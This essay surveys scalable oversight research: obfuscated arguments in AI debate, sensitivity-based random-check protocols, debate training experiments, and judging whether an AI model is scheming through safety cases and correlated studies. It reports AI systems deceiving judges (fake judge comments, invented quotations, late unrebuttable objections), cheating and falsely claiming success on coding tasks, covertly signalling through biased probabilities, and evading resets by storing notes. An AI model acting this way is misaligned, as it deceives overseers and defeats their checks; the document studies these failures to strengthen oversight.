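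Amplification has the same weakness. Barnes wrote in reply to a reader that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Suppose a person splits the question about RSA-2048 into 1,024 ranges and asks a copy of the model, for each range, whether it contains a prime factor. If the smaller prime is equally likely to be in any range, "no" is a sensible answer for each one and is right for 1,023 of them. The person combines the answers, concludes that RSA-2048 has no factors, and trains the next model to say so. People can't always distinguish this from a good split that led to a correct answer without expanding the entire tree of sub-questions.

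There is less evidence for this than for the logical construction. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that dishonest debaters can win this way. They had written several such arguments and found them convincing, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. She thought she might notice if an argument in mechanics looked needlessly complicated, but she would have no idea what a reasonable argument in quantum physics looked like.

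### Knowledge that has no short argument

Barnes and Christiano trace the problem to the difference between working something out step by step, as in logic or calculation, and recognizing patterns learned from many examples. Debate is good at checking steps, but an experienced physicist may be 90% sure of an answer mainly because similar approaches have worked before. She may not be able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies the same confidence and that a layperson can check at every step. If she tries, the argument won't follow the way she thinks, so her experience may not help her find a flaw in it.

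Some of a model's knowledge may have no short argument to support it. Suppose a model relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In principle, one debater could state how well the rule did on each half of the training data, and the opponent could dispute one of the figures. They could then split that half in the same way, and keep going until they reached a single example. But a model does not keep a record of how each rule did on each example, so neither debater could say which figure was wrong.

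Barnes and Christiano hoped that Christiano's proposal, *learning the prior* (also called imitative generalisation), might fill this gap. A model searches for written background beliefs that people find plausible and that would help them predict the training examples. People then use those beliefs to judge new cases. They can assess a general belief once, by how plausible it is and how well it helps them predict the examples, instead of demanding an argument for every answer that relies on it. But a useful set of beliefs could be too long for anyone to read, and people might then have to split it up to judge it.

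*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* uses AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of learned knowledge. AlphaFold probably succeeds because it has learned something about the cases that occur in practice. The debaters also have to learn what the judge would accept, which the earlier theory assumed they already knew. In the paper's model, they face a series of questions and receive only the judge's verdict on each debate, never the correct answer.

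In some cases in this model, debaters who compete can never learn to answer correctly, although debaters who cooperate would learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperation is not an easy remedy, because it assumes that both debaters want the judge to reach the truth, which competition was supposed to ensure.

A judge's errors can also multiply the debaters' mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, k wrong labels lead to roughly k extra mistakes. The paper constructs debates in which the debaters make only d mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to d × k if the judge errs k times. With d = 10, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could leave the debaters wrong about 10% of the time, up to a constant factor, however long they train. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how closely real debates resemble them.

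### Training models to debate

Language models were too weak in 2019 to replace the human debaters, but researchers have since trained them to debate. A 2023 attempt did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first success, on questions about long texts. The debaters in that study had to argue for a wrong answer about half the time.

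Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published stronger evidence in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as its judge. (In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model learns from another model's verdicts.) One copy of the model, Alice, solved a problem, and another, Bob, criticised her solution. The judge then voted eight times on whether her final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. Except in one comparison, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

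| How Alice was trained | Highest accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge saw only her solution | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge also saw Bob's critique | 74.7% | Stayed roughly level |
| Correct answers replaced the judge | 77.3% | Stayed roughly level |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. It raised peak accuracy by only two points, but the difference in what happened after the peak may matter more, because a developer without correct answers to test against can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

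When Alice had no opponent, she learned to deceive the judge. She added fake comments from the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did this about 90% of the time. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Making Alice set out her solution in short numbered steps did not make up for the lack of an opponent with a reason to attack them. Accuracy peaked lower than without the numbering and fell quickly.

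Bob also had bad habits. He pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped, but he quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters. In early runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at great length. The researchers had to limit his critiques to 150 words, which may also prevent him from explaining a subtle error. When they weakened the judge by making it answer briefly without reasoning first, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

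Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a similar experiment on easier problems, which other researchers described in a July 2026 update. The solver's accuracy rose there too, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded objections. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed that the solution was correct, then condemned it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

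A critic's dishonesty is tolerable if developers use only the solver. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they would keep the first answer from Alice, the solver, and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob, the critic, to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. This approach relies on both models really trying to win. If they were already misaligned, they could cooperate to fool the judge.

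It was also hard to train Bob to convince the judge of the truth. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when given the correct answers as feedback, but he improved only slowly when the researchers rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge's ability also matters. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for its answer unopposed. Debate gave better results only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

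The DeepMind experiment was not a real test against obfuscated arguments. The debaters exchanged two or three statements about a solution that the judge could read in full, and they never narrowed their dispute through successive levels of sub-questions. The judge could also solve about two thirds of the problems without help. The experiment shows that an opponent can make it harder to fool a weaker judge. It does not show what happens when the opponent knows that an answer is wrong but cannot find the mistake.

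### What the judge learns besides the verdict

Even in a debate that reaches the right verdict by honest means, the debaters can choose which true claims to make, how to phrase them and in what order to present them. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, ask how a debater could use this freedom if it wanted both to win and to influence the judge on some other matter. The rule about misleading implications does not prevent such influence, because it covers only what the claims imply about the question under debate.

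In one formal protocol, a debater works through a long calculation and states the probability that each bit of the result is 1. The protocol then sets the bit to 1 with that probability. The other debater can object at any point, and the judge rejects a stated probability only if it is too far from the true one. Suppose the true probability is 50% every time. The first debater could say 50.1% throughout to signal "yes" to some unrelated question, or 49.9% to signal "no". After a million bits, there will be about 501,000 ones for "yes" and 499,000 for "no", and chance will rarely shift either count by more than 1,000. The judge accepts each stated probability, and the bias is too small to change the outcome of the debate, but the total number of ones still reveals the signal.

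Holland and colleagues show that the information revealed in this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They did not train any models to do it, and a debater might have nothing to gain from such a message. Their remedy is to have the cross-examiner compare many consecutive reports, since a bias too small to see in one report becomes visible if it always points the same way. This gives the judge more work and limits only persistent biases.

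## Claims supported by many pieces of evidence

The dishonest debaters in the physics experiments could hide one false step in a long argument because the conclusion depended on every step. Many other conclusions would survive an error in some of the evidence for them. If two thirds of the published studies of a drug find that it works, a majority will still support it even if a few turn out to be flawed. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the most exact account so far of how much this tolerance for error helps a judge.

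In the paper's main example, an AI agent called Alice has carried out a social science research project, and a second AI system, Bob, looks for flaws in it. Alice claims that one of her modelling assumptions is justified. Everyone has agreed beforehand that the assumption counts as justified if a majority of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. The claim therefore splits into one question per paper, and the recombination rule is a majority vote.

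Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 papers at random and checks it, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of finding a false answer. With ten random checks, he would find at least one about 95% of the time.

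If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, the question and the rule are the same, but a single false answer makes her claim wrong. Checking one of the 50 papers at random would find that false answer only one time in 50, so Bob has to check all 50 to be sure.

### Measuring how well errors can hide

*Fractional block sensitivity*, or ρ, extends this reasoning to any recombination rule. It can be described by a game in which Alice falsifies enough sub-answers to change the combined answer, and Bob then checks one sub-answer. Both may choose at random. If both play as well as possible, Bob finds a false answer with probability 1/ρ. A low ρ therefore means that errors that change the combined answer are hard to hide.

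The formal definition is a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under a list of simple constraints. Let f be the recombination rule and z the list of claimed sub-answers. A set B of sub-answers is a *sensitive block* if changing every answer in B changes f(z). Give each sensitive block a weight w_B of at least 0. Then

ρ = the largest possible value of Σ w_B, provided that, for every sub-answer i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

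In the vote with 66 supporting papers, the smallest sensitive blocks are the sets of 17 supporting papers. Suppose we give all these sets equal weight, chosen so that the blocks containing any one supporting paper have a total weight of 1. Adding these totals over the 66 papers gives 66. This sum counts each block 17 times, once for each paper in it, so the blocks have a total weight of 66/17, or about 3.9. For a two-thirds majority among a very large number of papers, ρ is 4. If all n sub-answers must hold, each is a sensitive block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so ρ = n.

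Bob decides which sub-answer to check by solving the dual of the first linear program. The dual gives each sub-answer i a weight tᵢ of at least 0 and minimizes the total weight, subject to the weights in every sensitive block adding up to at least 1. By strong duality, the minimum is also ρ. Bob checks sub-answer i with probability tᵢ/ρ. In the vote, each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 have a weight of 0, so he is equally likely to check any of the 66.

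The weights can differ. Suppose the assumption must also pass a statistical test. The test can overturn the claim by itself, so it gets a weight of 1, which raises ρ to about 4.9. Bob should then check the test about a fifth of the time and a random supporting paper otherwise.

The value of ρ also depends on what Alice claims. If she says that none of the contract's 40 clauses breaks rule X, ρ is 40. If she says that clause 17 breaks it and the others don't, ρ is 1, because Bob only has to check clause 17.

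The same number, ρ, limits how much errors can grow. If each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are correlated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability by this property in the 2025 debate protocol, and their definition is equivalent to the linear program. With an error rate of 1% per clause, the verdict that all 40 clauses comply could be wrong up to 40% of the time, compared with the 33% worked out earlier for independent errors. With the same error rate per paper, the two-thirds vote is wrong at most about 4% of the time.

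### The debate, round by round

Before the debate, the two sides agree on a recombination rule, the depth d of the tree, and a limit on ρ. Alice then answers the root question, and each round goes as follows.

1. Alice splits the current question into sub-questions and answers all of them. She loses if the split does not fit the agreed rule, or if her sub-answers do not combine to give the answer she is defending.
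2. Bob calculates ρ for her split. If it is above the limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of her sub-answers at random, using the probabilities from the second linear program. Alice must defend that answer in the next round.

After d rounds, the judge answers the leaf question that they have reached. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

To prove that this works, suppose Alice is defending a false answer. At least one of her sub-answers must be false, because correct sub-answers would have combined to give the correct answer. Let B be the set of all her false sub-answers. Correcting every answer in B would change the combined answer, so B is a sensitive block, and its weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a false sub-answer with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice has to defend it in the next round. The probability that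 she is left with a false leaf after d rounds, and so loses, is at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

An honest Alice always wins if she knows the answers and can find splits within the limit. Bob does not need to know any of the answers. In the original theory of debate, he had to work out which of Alice's sub-answers was false, and an obfuscated argument made that impossible.

### How many checks a tree needs

One debate may have only a small chance of catching a lie, so the judge has to hold several. With about 3ρᵈ debates, the judge catches a false answer 95% of the time.

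Suppose the answer about each paper depends on 99 further sub-questions, and each of those depends on 99 more. The tree then has depth 3 and 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If the limit on ρ is 4, each debate catches a false root answer with probability at least 1/64, so fewer than 200 debates give 95% confidence. The table shows how these numbers depend on what Alice claims, assuming every split on the way down looks the same.

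| Alice's claim at each level | ρ | Chance that one debate catches a lie |
|---|---|---|
| A majority is needed and all 99 hold | 2.0 | 1 in 8 |
| A majority is needed and 90 hold | 2.2 | 1 in 11 |
| A majority is needed and 66 hold | 3.9 | 1 in 59 |
| A majority is needed and 50 hold | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 are needed and all 99 hold | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

When 66 of the 99 answers at each level support the claim, the root answer can be false only if at least 17³ = 4,913 leaves are false. When all 99 answers must hold, one false leaf is enough to make the root answer false, and the random debates take no less work than reading every leaf.

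Even with the two-thirds majority, errors can grow by a factor of 4 at each level in the worst case, so judges who are wrong about 1% of the leaves could be wrong about the root up to 64% of the time. This happens only if the mistakes fall where they do the most damage. Independent mistakes would almost never overturn a vote of 66 to 33, but mistakes with a common cause might.

The limit on ρ also stops the argument about RSA-2048. If Alice divides the possible factors into 1,024 ranges and claims that none of them contains a prime factor, ρ is 1,024 and she loses at once. But she would also lose if her argument had 1,024 necessary steps that were all true. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* defends this restriction by arguing that we should distrust any argument that relies on imprecise human judgement at every step and fails if one of those judgements is wrong.

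### Why other methods cannot do much better

If every split in a tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method of checking must ask the judge roughly ρᵈ questions. The proof holds even when the checker sees the whole tree at once, has an honest Bob to help, and can choose each question after hearing the previous answers.

Suppose the checker asks m leaf questions. The researchers show that the root answer can always be changed by changing a set of leaf answers that the checker's questions touch with probability at most m/ρᵈ. If the questions miss that set, the checker gets the same answers as before and cannot detect the change. A checker who is right at least 95% of the time both with and without the change must therefore ask at least 0.9ρᵈ questions. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 58 questions, so the protocol is within a small factor of the best possible.

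This lower bound has two important assumptions. The leaf questions must all be different, because if they were all the same, one answer would settle the whole tree. Human judgement must also be a black box: the checker can put questions to the judge but can't examine how the judge arrives at the answers. Some results about interactive proofs are much stronger because they use the code of the computation they check, but nobody can read the code of a human judgement.

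The proof also treats every combination of leaf answers as possible, but real answers constrain one another. For example, a checker who knew that several papers shared an assumption could test that assumption once. The bound applies to one tree, so it does not rule out a better way of splitting the same question.

### How debate became affordable for the debaters

Earlier work had already shown that debate can use very little of the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of a debate that the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's message to find the step, then reads Alice's result for it and the two earlier results it uses. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion steps.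 For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. But this result, like the original theory, assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption. Its example is an AI system that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Alice must write out her complete reasoning in steps a person could check. Bob can predict what a person would say about each step, so he can find a false one with a realistic amount of work, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The person then judges a small, fixed number of passages, however long the contract is. The method also allows for people who sometimes answer the same question differently. The paper's main theorem has a proof in Lean.

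This avoids obfuscated arguments because nothing stays hidden in a sub-question that Alice has not yet expanded. But the debaters have to expand everything. For the tree with 970,299 leaves, they have to write out and check every leaf, even though the person may have to judge only one. A programmer whose work had to pass this test would need to document how and why every line works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance.

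Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, again follows a single path through the tree. Bob states how likely each combination of sub-answers is and no longer has to say which sub-answer is false. Alice then chooses which sub-question to debate next. She earns points by showing that Bob's probabilities are wrong and predicting whether they are too high or too low. Code reviewers are often in Bob's position, since they may be unable to find a bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for more tests.

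Suppose Alice's argument depends on ten claims all being true, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which one. Bob can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks will probably be true, and Bob's estimate will then be off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point, so she gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

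A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against an honest argument. If all ten claims are true, he can say that exactly one is false, and an honest Alice can show only that he is slightly wrong about each. Stability prevents this. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim and Bob wants to deny it, he has to be off by at least about 25 percentage points on some paper, and Alice can choose that paper. The points at stake also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest Alice gains more when Bob's error is exposed than she lost in earlier rounds.

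If no stable argument exists, Alice loses even when she is right, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety. The first version of their main theorem mistakenly defined stability using the probability that each sub-answer was wrong given the others. The corrected definition uses the probability that each sub-answer is wrong on its own. Three of the four researchers who later designed the protocol with random checks found and fixed the mistake.

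The three protocols give different guarantees.

| Protocol | How much of the tree the debaters expand | What Bob has to do | When honesty wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | All of it | Point to a false step | On every question |
| Prover-estimator debate | One path | Estimate probabilities | On average over many questions |
| Debate with random checks | One path, repeated about ρᵈ times | Calculate ρ and pick at random | On every question, with high probability |

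In prover-estimator debate, Bob has a good strategy against each dishonest strategy Alice might use, but he may need a different one if she changes her approach. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training Bob several times as often as Alice. In the newer protocol, Bob can use the same procedure against any Alice, which should make training more stable.

Bob's estimates can also take a lot of computation. In the proof, the computation he is allowed grows in proportion to q × 2³ᵠ when a question is split into q parts, so the proof suits trees with only a few branches at each fork. For the 99 papers, 2³ᵠ alone is about 10⁸⁹. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, because constructing him requires the correct answers. Developers would have to rely on ordinary training to find him. In the newer protocol, Bob only has to count the supporting answers and pick one at random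 when the claim is decided by a simple vote.

### Checking one AI system without an opponent

All these protocols need two AI systems of similar ability that really argue against each other. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a judge can sometimes manage with one. The paper calls a computation *robust* if its output stays the same even when a small share ε of the human judgements in it is wrong. The AI system first commits to all the answers it used. If the output of a robust computation is false, more than a share ε of those answers must be false, so the judge is likely to find a false one by checking about 1/ε randomly chosen answers. The rest of the protocol prevents the system from changing its answers once it knows which ones the judge will check.

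Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement because human judgement is unreliable anyway, and that people could often achieve it by rephrasing a question or asking several people. They also explain that no such method can work for every computation, because the judge has to check every answer if the output depends on all of them being right.

Robustness counts false answers as a share of all answers, whereas ρ also depends on where they must be. In the tree with 970,299 leaves and a two-thirds majority at each level, 4,913 false leaves can change the root answer. That is about one leaf in 200, so uniform checks need a few hundred questions to be reliable. Bob's random path finds a false leaf about one time in 59 because he ignores the answers that do not support Alice's claim. A debate can also build its tree as it goes, while the method with one AI system needs the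 whole computation laid out in advance.

Chen and colleagues give a second method for cases where the answers come from a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so it is hard to give one false answer without giving many others. One can convert any database into this form, and the judge then needs to look up only one value. This does not contradict the lower bound, because the converted database is no longer a black box. But nobody knows how to convert a person's judgement this way.

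An examiner can restore an AI system to an earlier state, which is not possible with most other suspects. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this to avoid the cryptography in the most efficient earlier method for robust computations. The examiner saves the system's state, asks for one answer, restores the state and asks for another. The system cannot adjust the second answer to fit the first because it has no memory of the first.

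They tested this on the six-pixel classifier of handwritten digits that Irving and colleagues had used as a judge. The computation showed the classifier many different sets of six pixels from the same image and took a majority vote. As the number of votes rose from 256 to about 67 million, the examiner still had to check only about 76 of them, with a chance of error below one in a trillion. The number to check depends on the margin of the vote, not on the number of votes. For the largest votes, the examiner took about an eighth of the time needed to run the computation directly, but the system that had to prove its answer took about 60 times as long.

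The guarantee fails if the system can store notes somewhere the examiner does not reset. An AI agent with access to files or the internet could do this, so the examiner would have to cut off that access or reset everything the agent can write to. The experiment used a simple classifier in place of human judgement, and the researchers chose a computation designed to be robust.

### Which real questions have stable splits

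When prover-estimator debate appeared in 2025, one objection was that it rejects honest arguments along with obfuscated ones of the same form, so it should hardly change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. The difficulty had always been to reject only the obfuscated ones. The conclusions that caused trouble in the physics debates seemed to depend on long chains of steps, which the limit on ρ excludes.

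Defenders of the protocol replied that it still shows something about safety, namely that a dishonest debater can't expect to win by obfuscation, even against an opponent with only moderately more computing power. It is still unknown how often an honest debater can give a stable argument, but the defenders expect this to be possible when a claim has enough independent evidence. The honest debaters in the physics experiments may not have looked for independent lines of evidence. The newer protocol strengthens the point about obfuscation, because honesty wins on each question and not just on average. But it covers the same class of problems, so it doesn't strengthen the point about stable arguments.

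Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important questions either depend precisely on every step, as mathematical proofs do, or rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, as findings in empirical science do. Debaters could then prove the mathematical claims in Lean and debate the rest.

But a single project often contains both kinds. Suppose the conclusion of Alice's paper needs ten things to be true, and 66 of 99 published papers support each of them. The top split has a ρ of 10 and the lower ones have a ρ of about 3.9, so one debate catches a false conclusion at least one time in 39. If every leaf were necessary, random checks of a tree that size would catch it only one time in 990. Debate can therefore still catch false conclusions often enough when a few steps near the top are necessary, but not when there is a long chain of necessary steps.

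Some of these necessary steps have no published literature to support them. For example, Alice might have compared hundreds of subgroups and reported only the most surprising result. Her finding may then be worthless, however many papers support her other choices, and Bob can discover this only by looking at what she did. Stability does not help if the tree leaves out the question of whether she did this.

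A stable rule can also be wrong. The vote among published papers is hard to overturn, but one careful study may refute an assumption that most of a field has accepted. The conclusion that the assumption is justified will then be false, even though the random checks correctly confirm that most papers support it. The debaters could give the careful study a veto instead, but then the answer would again depend on a single judgement.

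Nobody has yet measured ρ for a varied set of real questions, and both debate papers are purely theoretical. In one proposed test, debaters who can read a textbook's proof of a theorem argue about whether it uses a certain other theorem, before a judge who can't read the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different but valid proof, so checking each step would not show which proof the textbook uses. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural, and it is unclear what would count as several independent pieces of evidence for that.

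## Deciding whether an AI model is safe to deploy

A developer deciding whether a new AI model is safe to deploy can collect plenty of evidence, much as Alice could count published papers. But there is no agreed rule for combining that evidence, and much of it may depend on the same assumptions. This is also the question where people most want a working method of supervision, because a model that only seems safe could do serious harm before anyone notices.

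Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the research needed to decide whether an AI model is safe to deploy. Each generation of agents works with human researchers to study the next. Together they produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of how likely the next generation is to be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their own successors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents that are not trying to sabotage this research could produce an assessment that is convincing and badly wrong.

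### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A *crisp task* has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks. A *fuzzy task* has no such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result. Working out what a research paper implies is a fuzzy task. So is deciding whether a picture contains a bus, since it is hard to write down exactly what makes something a bus.

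People recognise buses reliably, though, so they can easily supervise a system that does the same. Bowkis and colleagues focus on fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Asking more people does not help with these, because they tend to make the same mistake. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, so a vote among them would have endorsed the idea. They abandoned it after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

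Physicists recover from such errors by testing their ideas and revising them. Researchers who want to make a model more capable can do this too, by training it, measuring its performance and adjusting the training. Safety researchers can't release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it does harm. They have to measure something else, such as how honestly the model behaves in tests or how well a safety method works on weaker models, and then judge from the results how the new model would behave in use.

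In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, the researcher Joshua Clymer gives one reason why it is difficult to decide whether a model is safe to deploy. A fault may be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Suppose a model turns hostile in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations will miss this about 90% of the time, but if a service handles a million conversations a day, about 100 of them will be hostile.

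### Parts that remain matters of judgement

Splitting the safety question produces some crisp sub-questions, such as whether an experiment's code does what the paper claims, and others that are still fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of how relevant an experiment is to the next model when the researchers ran it on a different model that they had built to study a particular kind of misbehaviour. If the judge overrates the experiment's relevance, any assessment that relies on that judgement may be wrong, even if the experiment was faultless.

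The judge could split this question again and ask whether the two models are similar in size, whether they were trained similarly, and whether the misbehaviour would arise in the same way. These questions are easier, but someone still has to decide how much similarity is enough. The original proposals for amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling assumed that one person could judge each part clearly and correctly.

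Research by AI agents may be harder to judge than research by people. Developers train the agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Today's models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of its answers. The testers could recognise false claims of success because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they have no such check on an agent's conclusion that an experiment is relevant to the next model.

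### Ten studies with one assumption

Even if people judged every part correctly, they would still have to combine the verdicts. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new model is not scheming. If each study has a 20% chance of missing a scheming model, and the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

Now suppose all ten studies assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that a scheming model violates this assumption, in which case every study misses the scheming. This 5% is part of each study's overall 20% chance of missing it. When the assumption holds, each study misses about 15.8% of the time, and all ten almost never miss together. The chance that all ten miss is therefore about 5%, nearly half a million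 times higher than if their errors were independent.

Checking each study separately cannot reveal whether the studies share an assumption. A perfect reviewer would give each study a 20% chance of missing a scheming model in either case, so the ten verdicts would be the same, as they were for the two versions of the story about Amy and Mike. Each reviewer might even notice the assumption and correctly judge it 95% likely to hold. Somebody has to compare the reviews to see that all ten studies depend on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false.

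The table shows how the evidence accumulates for someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. It assumes a model that isn't scheming always passes.

| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if misses are independent | Chance of scheming if the studies share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 4.8% |

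After five studies, passing more of the same kind would barely reduce the chance that the model is scheming. Passing one study that does not depend on the assumption would reduce it far more, from 4.8% to about 1% if that study also misses a scheming model 20% of the time.

Comparing the studies in pairs would reveal some shared errors, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of studies can be related even when no two of them are. Suppose three studies look for the same danger, and there are four equally likely situations. In one, all three studies miss the danger. In each of the others, only one study misses it, and it is a different study each time. Each study then misses the danger half the time, and any two miss it together a quarter of the time, as they would if they were independent. But all three also miss it together a quarter of the time, while three independent studies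 would do so an eighth of the time.

Errors in different studies can be correlated because the agents that did the research share their training, the human reviewers share biases, or the studies use the same methods and concepts. These correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed it could not might become unreliable at once.

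Relying on fewer studies would leave fewer such relations to work out. A developer could ask an agent to pick the most important studies, but would then have to trust the agent's judgement.

### Safety cases

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power also have to combine many kinds of evidence about safety. They do this in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also applies the term to training.

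Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a stricter way of writing safety cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) because they had seen existing safety cases struggle with autonomous systems based on machine learning. Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied this method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) to the claim that deploying an AI model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.

A safety case of this kind is a decomposition tree made of claims, arguments and evidence. The main claim splits into two. One is that the model would not help attackers carry out known kinds of attack, and the other is that it poses no risk of new kinds. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the second claim depends partly on what the company would do if such an attack occurred. In an invented example, Barrett and colleagues have the company claim that it could detect a new kind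 of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim splits into three more:

- The company's monitoring would detect the attack within a day.
- The company would revise its safety case quickly enough.
- Its emergency procedure for shutting down the model would work.

These sub-claims do not quite prove the claim above them, because there might be delays between the steps. The method therefore requires a *side-claim* that explains why the parts are enough. Here, the side-claim is that the steps follow one another without delay. Evidence needs a side-claim too. A successful drill supports the claim that the emergency procedure works only if the drill resembled a real emergency.

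A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. It can contradict a claim, as a record of a shutdown that took ten days might. It can also cast doubt on the evidence, for example because the records of the drill are unreliable, or on the step from the evidence to the claim, for example because employees might ignore the procedure under pressure.

Side-claims often contain the most difficult judgements. In another part of the example, the company wants to show that a new kind of attack using AI would not cause more than a billion dollars of damage in seven days. Its evidence is that no new kind of attack has done so before. The side-claim is that past attacks are a good guide to attacks using AI. This is as hard to judge as whether an experiment is relevant to the next model. Writing the side-claim down shows critics what to examine, though it doesn't make the claim easier to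 judge.

The people who write a safety case for their own company's model have a motive to find it safe. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that other employees, and then outsiders, try to find defeaters. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. Outsiders may also question an assumption that everyone inside the company shares.

### Carrying confidence up the tree

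Once the argument is logically sound, *Assurance 2.0* offers two ways to calculate confidence in the main claim. Both start with a probability for each claim that rests directly on evidence and each side-claim. The *product* method multiplies the probabilities of all the claims that have to be true. The *sum-of-doubts* method adds their chances of being false and subtracts the total from 1.

Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on the claim about seven days. They assumed a 60% chance that the monitoring would work, 90% for the revision of the safety case and 80% for the shutdown. Multiplying these gives 43%, and the four side-claims reduce it to about 20%. With the sum-of-doubts method, the doubts add up to more than 100%, so the confidence is zero. For 95% confidence in this one claim, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts with either method. A complete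 safety case has many more parts, so it would need even higher confidence in each.

The product method assumes that the claims are independent. The sum-of-doubts method does not, although Barrett and colleagues say it does. Whether or not the claims are independent, the chance that at least one is false is never greater than the sum of their individual chances of being false.

Shared errors have opposite effects on claims that must all be true and on studies that support the same conclusion. If seven claims must all be true and each is 95% likely, multiplying the probabilities gives 70%, and the sum-of-doubts method guarantees at least 65%. If the claims were always true or false together, the chance that all seven are true would be 95%, so someone who wrongly assumed independence would be too cautious. With the ten studies, the same mistake makes a developer far too confident. Without knowing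 how the studies are related, the developer can be sure only that the chance of all ten missing is no higher than 20%, the figure for a single study.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for one claim might reduce the need for near-certainty about every part. How much they help depends on how different they really are. Bloomfield and Rushby have a formula for the value of a second piece of evidence, E₂, when one already has E₁ for a claim C:

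P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

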